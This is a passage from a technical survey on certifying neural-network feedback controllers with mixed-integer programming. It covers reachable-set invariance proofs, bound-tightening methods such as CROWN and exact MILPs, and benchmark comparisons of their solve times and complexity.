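A faster method encloses the states after one step in a box and uses that box as the starting set for the next step. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes this for a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output. Each box also contains unreachable states, and the next step carries them forward. For example, if a plant only rotates its state by one radian per step, the square |x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 1 turns without growing, and no coordinate ever exceeds 1.42. The boxes, however, grow by a factor of 1.38 per step, so the bound on each coordinate reaches almost 7 after six steps. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) reduces this excess by splitting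 the starting set into pieces and enclosing each one separately. The unrolled MILP doesn't accumulate this error, but it needs K copies of the network.

### From one step to all time

A check over K steps proves safety for only those K steps. For example, the defective network from the first section returns ±0.95 where |x| exceeds 1.9. When the system starts from |x| ≤ 1.91 under this network, the largest states over the first five steps are 1.915, 1.923, 1.934, 1.951 and 1.976, all within the limit of 2, but the state reaches 2.014 at the sixth step.

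Checking one-step containment would have revealed the problem immediately, because the first step takes the state from 1.91 to 1.915, outside the starting set. If the one-step reachable set lies inside S, the state is in S again after the first step, so the same bound applies to every later step and S is invariant. With the exact law, the one-step bound is 1.85, which is less than 1.9, so solving two MILPs, each with two binary variables, proves that |x| never exceeds 1.9 if it starts in that range.

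The program can include disturbances as additional variables. If an unknown force adds at most 0.04 to the state of the small plant at each step, the one-step maximum rises from 1.85 to 1.89, and |x| ≤ 1.9 is still invariant.

The loop can be safe even if one-step containment fails. Suppose the state can leave S but is always back inside after K steps and satisfies the constraints in between. The same argument then applies to every later block of K steps, so the constraints hold for all time. The engineer has to check that all the intermediate reachable sets satisfy the constraints and that the last one lies inside S. This is common in plants with position and velocity. If S is a box, a mass that starts at its edge and is moving outwards leaves S for a few steps before the controller can bring it back.

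For a task that ends, such as docking, a proof over a finite horizon may be enough. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as safe if every trajectory reaches a goal set within T steps and avoids all unsafe states on the way.

### Karg and Lucia's output range analysis

Karg and Lucia use reachable sets to prove both constraint satisfaction and asymptotic stability. Their proof has four conditions:

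1. The network's output respects the input limits on S. This takes one MILP per face of U. If the limits are simple intervals, two extra layers that clip the output make these MILPs unnecessary.
2. S lies within the state limits, and the one-step reachable set lies inside S.
3. Near the origin, the network is a stabilizing linear law on some invariant set R.
4. For some K, the K-step reachable set lies inside R.

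The first two conditions guarantee that all constraints hold for all time. Karg and Lucia call such an S control-invariant, but S is invariant under this particular network, which is a stronger property than the term usually implies. If the other two conditions also hold, every trajectory that starts in S converges to the origin.

Checking the third condition starts with finding which neurons are active at the origin. While no neuron switches, the network is an affine law u = K̂x + b. The offset b must be zero, and all eigenvalues of A + BK̂ must be below 1 in magnitude. R must lie where no neuron switches and this law respects the limits. For the small plant with the exact law, R is the interval |x| ≤ 1, on which the state halves at every step. From |x| ≤ 1.9, the reachable range shrinks to 0.861 at the sixth step, which is inside R, so six copies of the controller, with 12 binary variables,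 are enough to complete the proof of stability.

A trained network rarely meets the third condition, so Karg and Lucia adjust it after training by looking for the smallest change to the last layer that makes the network equal to the linear-quadratic regulator around the origin. This is a convex problem. The hidden layers stay the same, so the neurons still switch at the same states. A solution exists if the neurons that are on at the origin provide enough independent slopes. For a plant with two states and a single hidden layer, two such neurons with weights in different directions are enough. The adjusted controller is still an ordinary ReLU network and, unlike the one in the tube MPC certificate, needs no switch near the target.

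Karg and Lucia also remark, correctly, that a network without biases has no offset at the origin. This is of little help because every neuron in the first layer then switches at the origin. The region with a single linear law is therefore usually a wedge with its tip there, which is unlikely to contain all the states around the origin.

They tested the method on a plant with two states and one input, with limits |x₁| ≤ 5, |x₂| ≤ 5 and |u| ≤ 1. They call the plant a double integrator, but the matrices they print rotate the state by one radian per step, which describes an undamped oscillator. The set they print for the linear-quadratic regulator also fits these matrices, so they evidently certified the oscillator. Without control, its state circles the origin at a constant distance, so the result is weak evidence about unstable plants, where errors grow.

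The network had one hidden layer of ten neurons, plus two neurons to clip the output.

| | Constraint satisfaction | Asymptotic stability |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1 | 6 |
| Target set | S, with ten faces | R, with seven inequalities |
| MILPs | 10 | 7 |
| Binary variables in each | 12 | 72 |
| Result | proved | proved |

In simulation, the original and the adjusted network followed almost the same trajectories, but only the adjusted one converged to the origin. Karg and Lucia don't report solve times or name the solver, so their study doesn't show how long the method takes to run.

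### Choosing the starting set

The box defined by the state limits is often unsuitable as a starting set. In Karg and Lucia's plant, the second coordinate of the corner (5, 5) rises to 6.91 without control and to 6.07 with the full input of −1, so no controller can make the box invariant.

A better candidate is the set of states from which the MPC problem has a solution, which existing software can compute. Karg and Lucia used this set for a horizon of 3, where it covers roughly a third of the box. Sosnin and Tsay used the largest control-invariant set within the limits, but at its edge a network may have no room for error, as at x = 2 in the small plant.

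A finite horizon leaves some room for approximation error. After one step under the MPC, the rest of the plan is still valid, so the state lies in the smaller set for a horizon of N − 1. For the small plant with N = 3, the starting set is |x| ≤ 1.704, and the MPC moves a state at the edge to 1.556. A network can therefore err by up to 0.148 at the edge without the state leaving the set. With N = 10, the set extends to 1.983, but the permitted error at the edge is only 0.009.

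If the first candidate set S fails, the solver returns a state in S from which the closed loop leaves S, and the engineer then has several options.

Shrinking S helps if the failure is at its edge, but makes matters worse if the network has an offset at the origin. For example, if the small plant's network has a constant offset of 0.05, no interval |x| ≤ c with c < 0.1 is invariant.

**One method works backwards from the violations.** Akinwande and colleagues compute enclosures of backward reachable sets, which contain all states that may lead to an unsafe one. Excluding the starting states that lead to a violation leaves the outer approximations from the previous section. For the defective network, these are intervals that each fail the one-step test, but they shrink towards |x| ≤ 1.9, which passes. This method is harder to apply to larger plants because the states that a network sends into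 a given set can form many separate polytopes.

In *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026), Song, Wang and Yang train a second, invertible network that maps the state to new coordinates, until a box in those coordinates appears to be invariant. They then prove that it is, using the verifier that Li and colleagues describe. The box corresponds to a curved set in the original coordinates. The method found an invariant set for all 45 test systems. It leaves the controller unchanged, which matters when an authority has to certify a vendor's controller.

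One option is to retrain the controller. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes training a network until a chosen nonconvex set is invariant, which took 625 iterations for a double integrator. This cannot work for every set, as the paper notes and the corner (5, 5) illustrates.

### Comparison with the error-based and Lyapunov routes

| | Worst-case error | Lyapunov function | Reachable sets |
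|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | network and tube MPC law | network and MPC plans at two successive states | K copies of the network |
| Problem | two MILPs per input | indefinite MIQP | one MILP per face |
| Constraints hold for all time | yes | yes, on a sublevel set of the cost | yes, if the one-step set lies in S |
| Convergence to the origin | with a linear law near the target | yes, with a separate check near the origin | if the K-step set lies in R |
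| Certified starts | where the tube MPC problem has a solution | a sublevel set | S |

When only constraint satisfaction needs certifying, one-step containment is usually the smallest of these problems. On Sosnin and Tsay's plant, comparing a 60-neuron network with the MPC takes 168 binary variables, while checking containment takes 60. They infer that much of the difficulty comes from the MPC's constraints in the worst-case error problem, and from the copies of the network in the reachability problem, which they ran over four steps.

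Proving convergence this way can take a lot of computation, because K grows as S approaches the edge of the stable region. The network that clips −1.5x for the small plant is linear and stable within 2/3 of the origin. Starting states up to 1.9 from the origin can need 7 steps to reach that region, and those up to 1.99 can need 13. The Lyapunov test covers both sets with a single step.

The two methods also complement each other. If one-step containment already guarantees that the state cannot leave S, and the optimal cost falls at every nonzero state in S, then every trajectory that starts in S converges, including those that start outside the largest sublevel set.

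The error-based approach is suitable when a tube MPC is available and its margins are acceptable. A retrained network needs only a new error bound, which also limits how far its control inputs can differ from the MPC's. Reachability analysis does not limit this difference. On the small plant, for example, the law u = −0.5x leaves the state unchanged, so it passes the containment test on |x| ≤ 2 but never brings the plant to its target.

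Containment applies even to networks that have no usable baseline. If a network imitates a nonlinear MPC or comes from reinforcement learning, there may be no MPC law that a solver can encode exactly and no known Lyapunov function. The reachability MILP is still exact as long as the network is piecewise affine and the plant is linear.

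## Tightening the bounds before the solver starts

Wide bounds L and U on the neurons' pre-activations can greatly slow the solver, especially in the K-step reachability problem. Bound tightening means computing narrower valid bounds before solving the main problem. This can take longer than solving the main problem, so the engineer has to decide how much tightening is worthwhile.

### Why narrow bounds help

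In the linear relaxation, the big-M constraints allow any output z from max(0, a) up to a straight line that rises from 0 at a = L to U at a = U:

z ≤ U(a − L)/(U − L).

At a = 0 the neuron outputs 0, but the relaxation allows up to −UL/(U − L). This is 0.5 for bounds of −1 and 1, and 5 for bounds of −10 and 10. For bounds of −0.1 and 10 it is only about 0.1, because the error is never larger than the smaller of |L| and U. These errors accumulate from layer to layer. In a deep network the relaxation's maximum can be far above the true maximum, and branch and bound must then explore many more branches.

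Tightening can also show that a neuron is always on or always off, which removes its 0-1 variable and halves the number of possible on-off assignments. Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues (2024) call such neurons "stabilized" in *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*.

*Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (2026) warns that very wide bounds also cause numerical trouble. Solvers accept a 0-1 variable that is within a small tolerance of 0 or 1. With a tolerance of 0.00001 and U = 100,000, a neuron that counts as off can still output 1, and the solver may report a violation that the network never produces. Many solvers also accept indicator constraints, such as "if s = 0 then z = 0", and choose the constants themselves, but the relaxation is then only as tight as the bounds the solver can find.

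### Interval propagation

Interval propagation takes almost no time, but its errors multiply from layer to layer. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Tsay, 2026) gives the width of a neuron's pre-activation range as the sum of its input widths, each multiplied by the magnitude of its weight. Ten inputs of equal width with weights of magnitude 0.5 give a range five times as wide as each input's. If that range is centred on zero, the ReLU removes half of it, which leaves a factor of 2.5 per layer. Over the 24 hidden layers of a four-step problem with a six-layer controller, this factor would compound to about 3.5 billion.

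Interval arithmetic makes the ranges too wide because it combines extreme values that can't occur together. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the looseness to dependencies between neurons, some of which are never on at the same time. For example, max(0, x) + max(0, −x) equals |x|. For x between −1 and 1, each neuron outputs at most 1, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2. The linear relaxation limits the two outputs to (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1, the true maximum, for every x. If the next neuron computes max(0, |x| − 1.5), interval arithmetic bounds its pre-activation between −1.5 and 0.5, so the neuron needs a 0-1 variable. With the relaxation, the upper bound is −0.5, so the neuron is always off.

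The same problem arises between the state and the input of a closed loop. The MPC law of the small plant x⁺ = 1.5x + u clips −x to the interval from −1 to 1, which the network

u = 1 − max(0, 2 − max(0, 1 − x))

reproduces exactly. Starting from |x| ≤ 1.9, intervals correctly put u between −1 and 1. But if they treat x and u as independent, the bound on the next state is 1.5 · 1.9 + 1 = 3.85. This combines x = 1.9 with u = +1, although the controller applies −1 there. After the second step, the bound is 1.5 · 3.85 + 1 = 6.775. The true limits are 1.85 and 1.775, so the bounds grow while the actual range shrinks.

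### Linear bound propagation

CROWN, a widely used method of linear bound propagation, keeps the dependence on x. For each neuron that may be on or off, it bounds the output between two lines. The upper line is the one given above, and the lower line is αa, with a slope α between 0 and 1. As Li and colleagues explain, the calculation runs backwards from the quantity of interest. For an upper bound, it replaces each neuron's output by the upper line if its coefficient is positive and by the lower line if its coefficient is negative. It then substitutes that layer's weights and repeats until only x is left. The maximum of the resulting linear function over a box is easy to compute. The same calculation, applied to each neuron in turn, gives the bounds on the neurons. One backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient.

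In the small plant, let z₁ be the output of the inner neuron and z₂ that of the outer one, so that x⁺ = 1.5x + 1 − z₂. The lower line with slope 1 gives z₂ ≥ 2 − z₁, and the upper line gives z₁ ≤ 0.763(1.9 − x). Substituting both gives

x⁺ ≤ 0.737x + 0.45,

which is at most 1.85 for |x| ≤ 1.9. Repeating the calculation from |x| ≤ 1.85 gives 1.775. Both limits are exact in this example.

The slope of the lower line matters. CROWN picks 0 or 1 for each neuron by a fixed rule, while its successor α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient descent. Consider the function

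g(x) = max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 0.5)

for x between −1 and 1. It rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and then falls. The pre-activation of the second neuron lies between −1.5 and 0.5, mostly below zero, so CROWN chooses slope 0. The resulting bound is 1, no better than the interval bound. A slope of 0.25 lowers it to 0.75, and no other slope does better.

### Solving linear programs and MILPs for the bounds

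Optimization-based bound tightening solves two problems per neuron, one to minimize its pre-activation and one to maximize it. Each problem includes only the layers before that neuron. A faster version solves only their linear programming relaxations. For g, this gives 0.75 again. Sosnin and Tsay note that α-CROWN, once fully converged, gives the same bounds as these linear programs do with the big-M formulation.

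Linear programs can also use the exact shape of the starting set, whereas interval propagation starts from a box around it. If the starting set is the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1, a linear program gives an upper bound of 1 on the pre-activation x₁ + x₂, while interval propagation gives 2.

Zhao and colleagues point out that intervals, CROWN and α-CROWN can never give tighter bounds than these linear programs, and conclude that tightening the bounds further requires treating the 0-1 variables explicitly. This is true of the big-M relaxation, but linear programs based on the partitioned formulation can give tighter bounds without branching.

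Exact tightening keeps the 0-1 variables as integers and solves two MILPs per neuron. For g, it gives the true maximum of 0.5. If the next neuron computes max(0, g − 0.6), only the exact method shows that this neuron is always off. However, the MILPs for neurons in the last layers can be almost as hard to solve as the main problem.

Zhao and colleagues reduce this computation time by including only a window of the last few layers before each neuron. The bounds already computed for the layer where the window starts replace everything before it. For networks of a fixed width, the total time then grows in proportion to depth. Sosnin and Tsay tested windows of a single layer. Short windows lose dependencies, as intervals do. In the small plant, a window that contains only the last neuron again treats the state and the input as independent and gives 3.85.

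The solver can also stop early once it has proved that a pre-activation cannot exceed zero, because the neuron is then off and the exact maximum no longer matters. If the solver reaches a time limit, the engineer can use the bound it has proved, as *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2019) notes, but not the best solution found so far. For example, if an interrupted solver has found the value 0.3 for g but proved only that g ≤ 0.75, using 0.3 as the upper bound would invalidate the certificate.

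### Four steps with a 60-neuron network

Sosnin and Tsay compared these methods on a plant with four states and two inputs. They trained 100 deep networks with six layers of ten neurons (6×10) and 100 wide networks with one layer of 60 (1×60). Each network learned from 30,000 samples of an MPC with a horizon of 9. For each network, they computed how far the reachable set extends in one random direction after K = 4 steps. They limited the solver to one hour per problem and 32 processor threads.

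The relaxation gap below is the difference between the relaxation's optimum and the true optimum, in percent. These are the results for the deep networks:

| Method, 6×10 | Relaxation gap (%) | Bounding time (s) | Solve time (s) | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2,217,424 | 0.03 | 996 | 76 |
| CROWN | 463,992 | 1.35 | 933 | 73 |
| α-CROWN | 8,302 | 65 | 572 | 82 |
| Single-layer windows | 66,960 | 1.65 | 809 | 76 |
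| Linear programs, big-M | 5,016 | 9.4 | 423 | 86 |
| Linear programs, 2 groups | 4,168 | 38 | 345 | 86 |
| Linear programs, 4 groups | 3,134 | 85 | 272 | 96 |
| Exact MILPs | 40 | 1,126 | 5.7 | 100 |

For the wide networks, the solver finished all 100 problems with every method:

| Method, 1×60 | Relaxation gap (%) | Bounding time (s) | Solve time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 15,089 | 0.03 | 63 |
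| CROWN | 850 | 0.53 | 76 |
| α-CROWN | 338 | 4.0 | 50 |
| Single-layer windows | 12,927 | 0.52 | 65 |
| Linear programs, big-M | 293 | 3.6 | 44 |
| Linear programs, 2 groups | 236 | 16 | 33 |
| Linear programs, 4 groups | 195 | 36 | 30 |
| Exact MILPs | 25 | 431 | 7.8 |

The solve times are averages over only the problems that the solver finished with every method. For the deep networks, these are at most 73 of the 100 problems, and probably the easier ones.

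On the deep networks, α-CROWN took seven times as long as the big-M linear programs and gave a larger gap. Sosnin and Tsay stopped it after 20 iterations, before it had converged, and networks this small gain little from running on a graphics processor. For the wide networks, single-layer windows hardly improved on interval bounds. This is probably the same effect as in the small plant, since a one-layer window separates the state from the input at every step.

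Compared with interval bounds, CROWN reduced the relaxation gap of the deep networks by almost 80%, yet the solver finished three fewer problems. Solvers tighten bounds themselves before branching, which may explain why moderately better bounds made so little difference.

In a separate comparison over three steps with a four-layer controller, only the exact bounds on the state shrank from step to step, as they should for a loop that settles. The other bounds all grew exponentially with depth, though most grew far more slowly than the interval bounds. Sosnin and Tsay's plant settles even without control, since the matrix they print has no eigenvalue above about 0.68 in magnitude. An unstable plant could make the growth worse, because its dynamics would amplify any overestimate at each step.

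Tightening helped much less in their worst-case error problems, because it leaves the constraints of the MPC law unchanged.

### When exact tightening pays

An engineer can compute the bounds once for a given network, starting set and number of steps, and reuse them for every direction. For the deep networks, exact tightening took 1,126 seconds, 1,041 more than the linear programs with four groups, but then saved 272 − 6 = 266 seconds per direction. Exact tightening therefore takes less time overall from about four directions onward (1,041/266 = 3.9).

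| Exact tightening compared with | Directions to break even, 6×10 | Directions to break even, 1×60 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1.1 | 7.9 |
| Linear programs, big-M | 2.7 | 11.9 |
| Linear programs, 4 groups | 3.9 | 18.1 |

Enclosing this plant's reachable set takes at least five directions, because a bounded polytope in four dimensions has at least five faces. By these averages, exact tightening is always the fastest method for the deep networks when that many directions are needed. Checking a single limit takes only one direction, and the linear programs with four groups then take 357 seconds in total, compared with 1,132 for the exact method.

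Exact tightening also gives the exact range of every state at every step. If the limits are simple intervals, these ranges may already show whether the plant stays within them, in which case the main problem does not need to be solved.

The break-even point is only a rough guide. The bounding times appear to be averages over all 100 networks, whereas the solve times exclude every network on which any method timed out. Including those networks would probably increase the time saved per direction, so exact tightening may break even after fewer directions. The estimate also comes from a single plant, with one random direction per network.

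### Results on image classifiers

*Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues, 2023) compared bounds from linear programs with exact bounds from MILPs on 96 networks that recognize handwritten digits. The bounds were very similar. In the worst case, a network with ten layers of 100 neurons, the bound from the linear program was twice the exact one. But the relative difference grew exponentially from layer to layer. In verification problems, crude bounds worked as well as any on shallow networks, linear programs did best overall, and exact bounds did best on the deepest networks.

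Badilla and colleagues therefore suggest crude bounds for the first layers, linear programs for the middle ones and exact MILPs for the deepest. Sosnin and Tsay suggest the opposite, with tight methods early and fast ones later. The first approach makes sense because fast methods lose the most accuracy in late layers. The second makes sense because exact MILPs are quickest to solve in early layers, where any improvement also narrows every later range. Neither group tested its suggestion. For a closed loop over several steps, an engineer could start with exact bounds and switch to linear programs once the MILPs begin to reach their time limit.

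Zhao and colleagues used 85 verification problems for larger digit classifiers, with 256 neurons per layer and 756 neurons on average. They allowed 20 minutes per problem.

| Method | Neurons that still need a 0-1 variable | Problems decided | Average total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 634 | 37 | 712 |
| CROWN | 302 | 62 | 349 |
| α-CROWN | 269 | 61 | 346 |
| Exact MILPs, all earlier layers | 102 | 79 | 202 |
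| Exact MILPs, windows of 2 to 5 layers | 102 | 80 | 155 |

In theory, windows can never give tighter bounds than MILPs over all the earlier layers. They did about as well because each MILP had a 30-second limit, which the larger ones probably reached more often. On one problem, a window of three layers stabilized almost as many neurons as the full depth, while a window of two stabilized none in the third and fourth layers. Zhao and colleagues ran the MILPs on 512 processor threads, so they would take much longer on an ordinary workstation. When little time was available, the methods that needed less computation decided more problems.

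Later work also moves tightening to graphics processors. For example, *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) describes algorithms that refine the bounds at any layer without an external solver.

### Training for narrow bounds

All these methods take the trained network as given. Tsay instead adds a penalty to the training objective. One version penalizes the average width of the interval bounds, and another penalizes each neuron's distance from being always on or always off. Without a penalty, minimizing the output of a network with five hidden layers of 25 neurons exceeded the 30-minute limit. With a moderate penalty on width, most problems on the two simpler test functions took less than a second. In networks with three hidden layers, the number of neurons that needed a 0-1 variable fell from 75 to between 32 and 43.

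With the same penalty, training took 1.4 to 1.7 times as long. The mean squared error on test data was about the same for networks with two and three hidden layers but 75% higher for those with five. Tsay also tested a penalty on the relaxation gap itself. It nearly eliminated the gap but left as many neurons undecided as before, and training took 5 to 10 times as long.

Pruning, which removes connections or whole neurons from a trained network, has a similar effect. In *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks*, Lastruccio, Schulte and colleagues (2026) tested more than 1,000 networks and found that pruning made the optimization 10 to 10,000 times faster.

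Setting weights to zero can widen interval bounds, although they also state as a theorem that it never does. For example, the neuron max(0, y₁ − y₂ − 0.5) is always off when y₁ is between 0 and 1 and y₂ is between 2 and 2.1. If pruning removes y₂, the pre-activation lies between −0.5 and 0.5. That range is slightly narrower than before, but the neuron now needs a 0-1 variable, and its output varies between 0 and 0.5 instead of staying at zero. The ranges in the next layer can therefore widen, so an engineer who prunes a network should recompute every bound.

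Tsay used test functions, and Lastruccio and colleagues studied a chemical process, so neither study tested a controller. Both measured average accuracy, which is weak evidence of accuracy at the worst state. A controller trained or pruned in this way might be easier to check and still fail certification.

### Choosing a method

For networks with fewer than about 100 neurons, these results suggest the following order:

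1. Compute interval and linear bounds, including bounds on the states, which takes a second or two. If the state bounds already lie within the limits, the property is proved without a MILP.
2. Otherwise, tighten the bounds with big-M linear programs. For a network with one hidden layer, this is usually enough.
3. For a deep network over several steps, use linear programs with the partitioned formulation if there are up to three directions to check.
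4. With four or more directions, solve exact MILPs with a time limit on each, and keep the solver's proven bound whenever it reaches the limit.

Each method should start from the bounds that the previous one found. If two methods give different valid bounds for a neuron, the tighter one is safe to use. Widening each bound slightly before using it is also sensible, because solvers work with rounded numbers.

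The bounds are valid only for the network, starting set and time step the engineer used to compute them. They remain valid if the starting set shrinks, but the engineer has to recompute them if the set grows or the network changes.

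## How the cost grows and where it becomes prohibitive

Tighter bounds let the solver certify larger networks, but certification still becomes impractical at some size because each extra 0-1 variable can double the number of cases the solver has to rule out. *Scalable Mixed-Integer Optimization with Neural Constraints via Dual Decomposition* (2025) notes that the size of a big-M program grows roughly in proportion to the network, while the time to solve it grows faster, often exponentially.

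### What NP-completeness implies

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. Verification here means deciding whether some input in a given set makes the network's output satisfy given linear inequalities, such as those that describe a violation. NP-complete problems are the hardest among those whose solutions can be checked quickly. No known algorithm solves every instance of such a problem in time bounded by a fixed power of its size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

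Verifying ReLU networks is hard in general because a network can encode a logical satisfiability problem. If the inputs p, q and r lie between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false, the expression 1 − max(0, r − p − q) equals 1 when the clause "p or q or not r" is true and 0 when it is false. The expression p − max(0, 2p − 1) is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and positive in between, so it detects values that are neither true nor false. A network that adds up an expression like the first for each of k clauses and subtracts the second for every variable can output k only if some assignment of true and false satisfies all the clauses. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is NP-complete, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks would solve that problem too.

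A reported violation can be checked by running the network at the state where it occurs. Proving that no violation exists requires the whole branch-and-bound tree, which can be exponentially large.

The theorem concerns the worst case over all networks, so it does not determine how long certifying a particular controller takes. The construction also needs one input for every logical variable, while many controllers have only a few states. If the plant has two states and the network has one hidden layer of 60 neurons, each neuron switches along a straight line in the plane. Sixty lines divide the plane into at most 1 + 60 + 1,770 = 1,831 regions, so at most 1,831 of the 2⁶⁰ on-off assignments can occur. For a fixed number of states and layers, the number of regions grows at most polynomially with the number of neurons.

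Stability is harder to decide than a property of a single step. Detailleur and colleagues cite a result that deciding asymptotic stability is in general NP-hard, even for a network with one neuron. One neuron is either on or off, so two linear programs are enough to check a single step. But stability concerns all future steps, and k steps allow up to 2ᵏ on-off sequences. The certification methods avoid this problem by testing a sufficient condition over one step or a fixed number of steps.

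Some methods keep the network out of the mixed-integer program. *Scalable Mixed-Integer Optimization with Neural Constraints via Dual Decomposition* alternates between a mixed-integer problem of fixed size and forward and backward passes through the network, so the time per iteration grows only linearly with the network's size. An engineer could use such a method to search for violations, but a failed search would not prove that there are none, because following the gradients from the backward passes can end at a local maximum.

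### Counting the 0-1 variables

A network needs one 0-1 variable for each neuron whose state the bounds do not decide. An encoded MPC law needs one for each limit. For a plant with n states, m inputs and a horizon of N, simple upper and lower limits on every state and input give

2N(n + m)

variables. Terminal sets and the extra constraints of a tube MPC add more. The following counts are arithmetic based on this formula, before any bound tightening.

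| Plant | States | Inputs | Horizon | Variables for the MPC | Neurons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sosnin and Tsay's plant | 4 | 2 | 9 | 108 | 60 | 168 |
| DC-DC converter, tube MPC | 2 | 1 | 20 | 120 | 100 | 220 |
| Li and You's masses | 12 | 3 | 20 | 600 | 576 | 1,176 |
| Plant with 12 states and 4 inputs | 12 | 4 | 20 | 640 | not specified | over 640 |

Comparing the network with the MPC requires the total number of variables in the last column. The direct Lyapunov test requires the same number, and its nonconvex objective adds further branching. A reachability problem over K steps needs K variables for each neuron and none for the MPC. For Li and You's masses, that means 576 variables for one step and 2,304 for four.

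Not all 2¹⁰⁸ assignments for Sosnin and Tsay's MPC are possible, because an upper and a lower limit on the same quantity cannot both be active. Excluding the impossible ones leaves 3⁵⁴, or about 6 × 10²⁵. Their plan has 9 × 2 = 18 unknown inputs, and at any state the encoding needs at most 18 active limits to describe the optimum. Requiring the MPC's 0-1 variables to add up to 18 or less therefore excludes no state and leaves about 3 × 10¹⁹ assignments. An engineer can add both restrictions to the program as linear constraints, and can also solve one linear program per limit to find the limits that no permitted plan can reach and delete their variables.

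### Worst-case error with a horizon of 9

Sosnin and Tsay's second experiment shows how hard a program with 168 binary variables can be to solve. They computed the worst-case error of deep (6×10) and wide (1×60) networks, the same two kinds as in their reachability problems, again with a one-hour limit. The bound width below is the average width of the computed range of the network's output.

| Bounding method | Bound width, 6×10 | Solve time (s) | Solved of 100 | Bound width, 1×60 | Solve time (s) | Solved of 100 |
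|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 130 | 1,238 | 67 | 32.6 | 2,173 | 19 |
| CROWN | 51.6 | 1,099 | 66 | 30.8 | 2,051 | 19 |
| α-CROWN | 36.5 | 1,189 | 63 | 30.4 | 2,729 | 25 |
| Linear programs, big-M | 33.4 | 1,081 | 67 | 30.4 | 1,795 | 23 |
| Linear programs, 2 groups | 27.6 | 1,017 | 69 | 29.0 | 1,803 | 24 |
| Linear programs, 4 groups | 26.5 | 982 | 68 | 28.8 | 1,816 | 24 |
| Single-layer windows | 33.1 | 936 | 68 | – | – | – |
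| Exact MILPs | 22.8 | 885 | 73 | 28.8 | 1,820 | 25 |

For the deep networks, exact bounds reduced the average solve time by 29% compared with interval bounds. In the reachability problems, the reduction was over 99%. Computing the bounds never took more than 6 seconds on average, so the tightest ones are worth computing here, but most of the solve time remains. Sosnin and Tsay attribute this to the encoding of the MPC, which tighter bounds on the network do not change.

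That explanation is plausible, but it does not explain why the solver finished about three times as many problems for deep networks as for wide ones. Both kinds were checked against the same MPC and had the same number of neurons. Looser bounds cannot be the reason either, because the wide networks' interval bounds were already close to exact. One possible reason is that fixing the neurons in the first layer of a deep network narrows the ranges of later neurons and decides some of them. In a wide network, fixing one neuron affects the others only by restricting the state.

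In the reachability problems the order was reversed, and verification timed out only for deep networks. Over four steps, the bounds loosen through a chain of 24 hidden layers in a deep network, compared with only four in a wide one. An engineer who can choose the architecture should therefore first decide which property to certify.

The average solve times again cover only the problems that the solver finished with every method, at most 19 of 100 for the wide networks. Even with exact bounds, the solver ran for the full 3,600 seconds on 75 of the 100 wide networks, so the average over all 100 was at least 2,700 seconds rather than the reported 1,820.

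Sosnin and Tsay's experiment also addressed a harder problem than certification, because it looked for the exact worst-case error, while a stability certificate only requires that the error stay below a given budget e. A solver can often determine whether it does in less time, particularly if the worst-case error is far from e. The engineer can replace the objective with the constraint that the error is at least e. If the solver proves that no state satisfies this constraint, the network passes.

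### Does the number of states matter?

Schwan and colleagues measured how solve time changes with the depth and width of the network, the horizon of the baseline MPC, and the certification method. These choices determine how large the program is and whether it is linear or quadratic. For their converter, another layer of 50 neurons adds 50 binary variables, and increasing the horizon from 10 to 20 adds 60. Moving from the error test to the Lyapunov test leaves the number of binary variables about the same but turns the MILP into an indefinite MIQP.

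They also claim that the cost does not depend on the number of states. This is correct in a narrow sense. The states are continuous variables, so an extra state adds no 0-1 variable if the network and the number of MPC limits stay the same. A plant with limits only on its inputs comes close to this case, since its MPC needs 2Nm such variables however many states it has.

In most applications, the number of limits grows with the number of states. With a horizon of 20, each state with an upper and a lower limit adds 40 binary variables. Going from 4 such states to 12 adds 320, not counting those for the terminal set, which usually also has more faces in higher dimensions.

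The network usually has to grow as well. Li and You certified a network with 24 neurons for a plant with two states, and used 576 neurons for one with twelve. The quantity that determines the sufficient network size in their theorem also grows. At the largest permitted deviation from the MPC, it is about 2 × 10¹² for the first plant and on the order of 10⁶⁷ for the second. These are upper estimates, and the one for the double integrator was far too high, so they are weak evidence about the size of networks that work in practice.

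Adding states increases the number of possible on-off patterns even when the number of neurons stays the same. A hidden layer of 60 neurons allows at most 1,831 patterns with two states, 523,686 with four, and about 1.8 trillion with twelve, although the number of 0-1 variables is still 60. Branch and bound does not visit all these patterns, but when more of them are possible, it can discard fewer branches as infeasible.

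This may be why the converter, with at least 220 binary variables and two states, was manageable while many of Sosnin and Tsay's problems, with 168 variables and four states, were not. The two studies also used different plants, networks and computers, so we cannot isolate the effect of the states by comparing them. The number of neurons predicted solve time poorly in Fabiani and Goulart's results. Their two smallest networks differed by one neuron, but one took ten times as long as the other. The explicit MPC law also took much longer to compute in the slower case, so the MPC probably caused much of the difference.

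Schwan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can require more computation than explicit MPC in the worst case. Explicit MPC must find every combination of constraints that can be active, while the mixed-integer program may have to consider each combination with every activation pattern of the network's neurons. In practice, pruning can make the mixed-integer program require less computation than explicit MPC, as it did in four of Fabiani and Goulart's six cases.

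### Controllers certified so far

The studies that report certificates, or attempts at them, cover the following range:

| Plant | States | Neurons | Property | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
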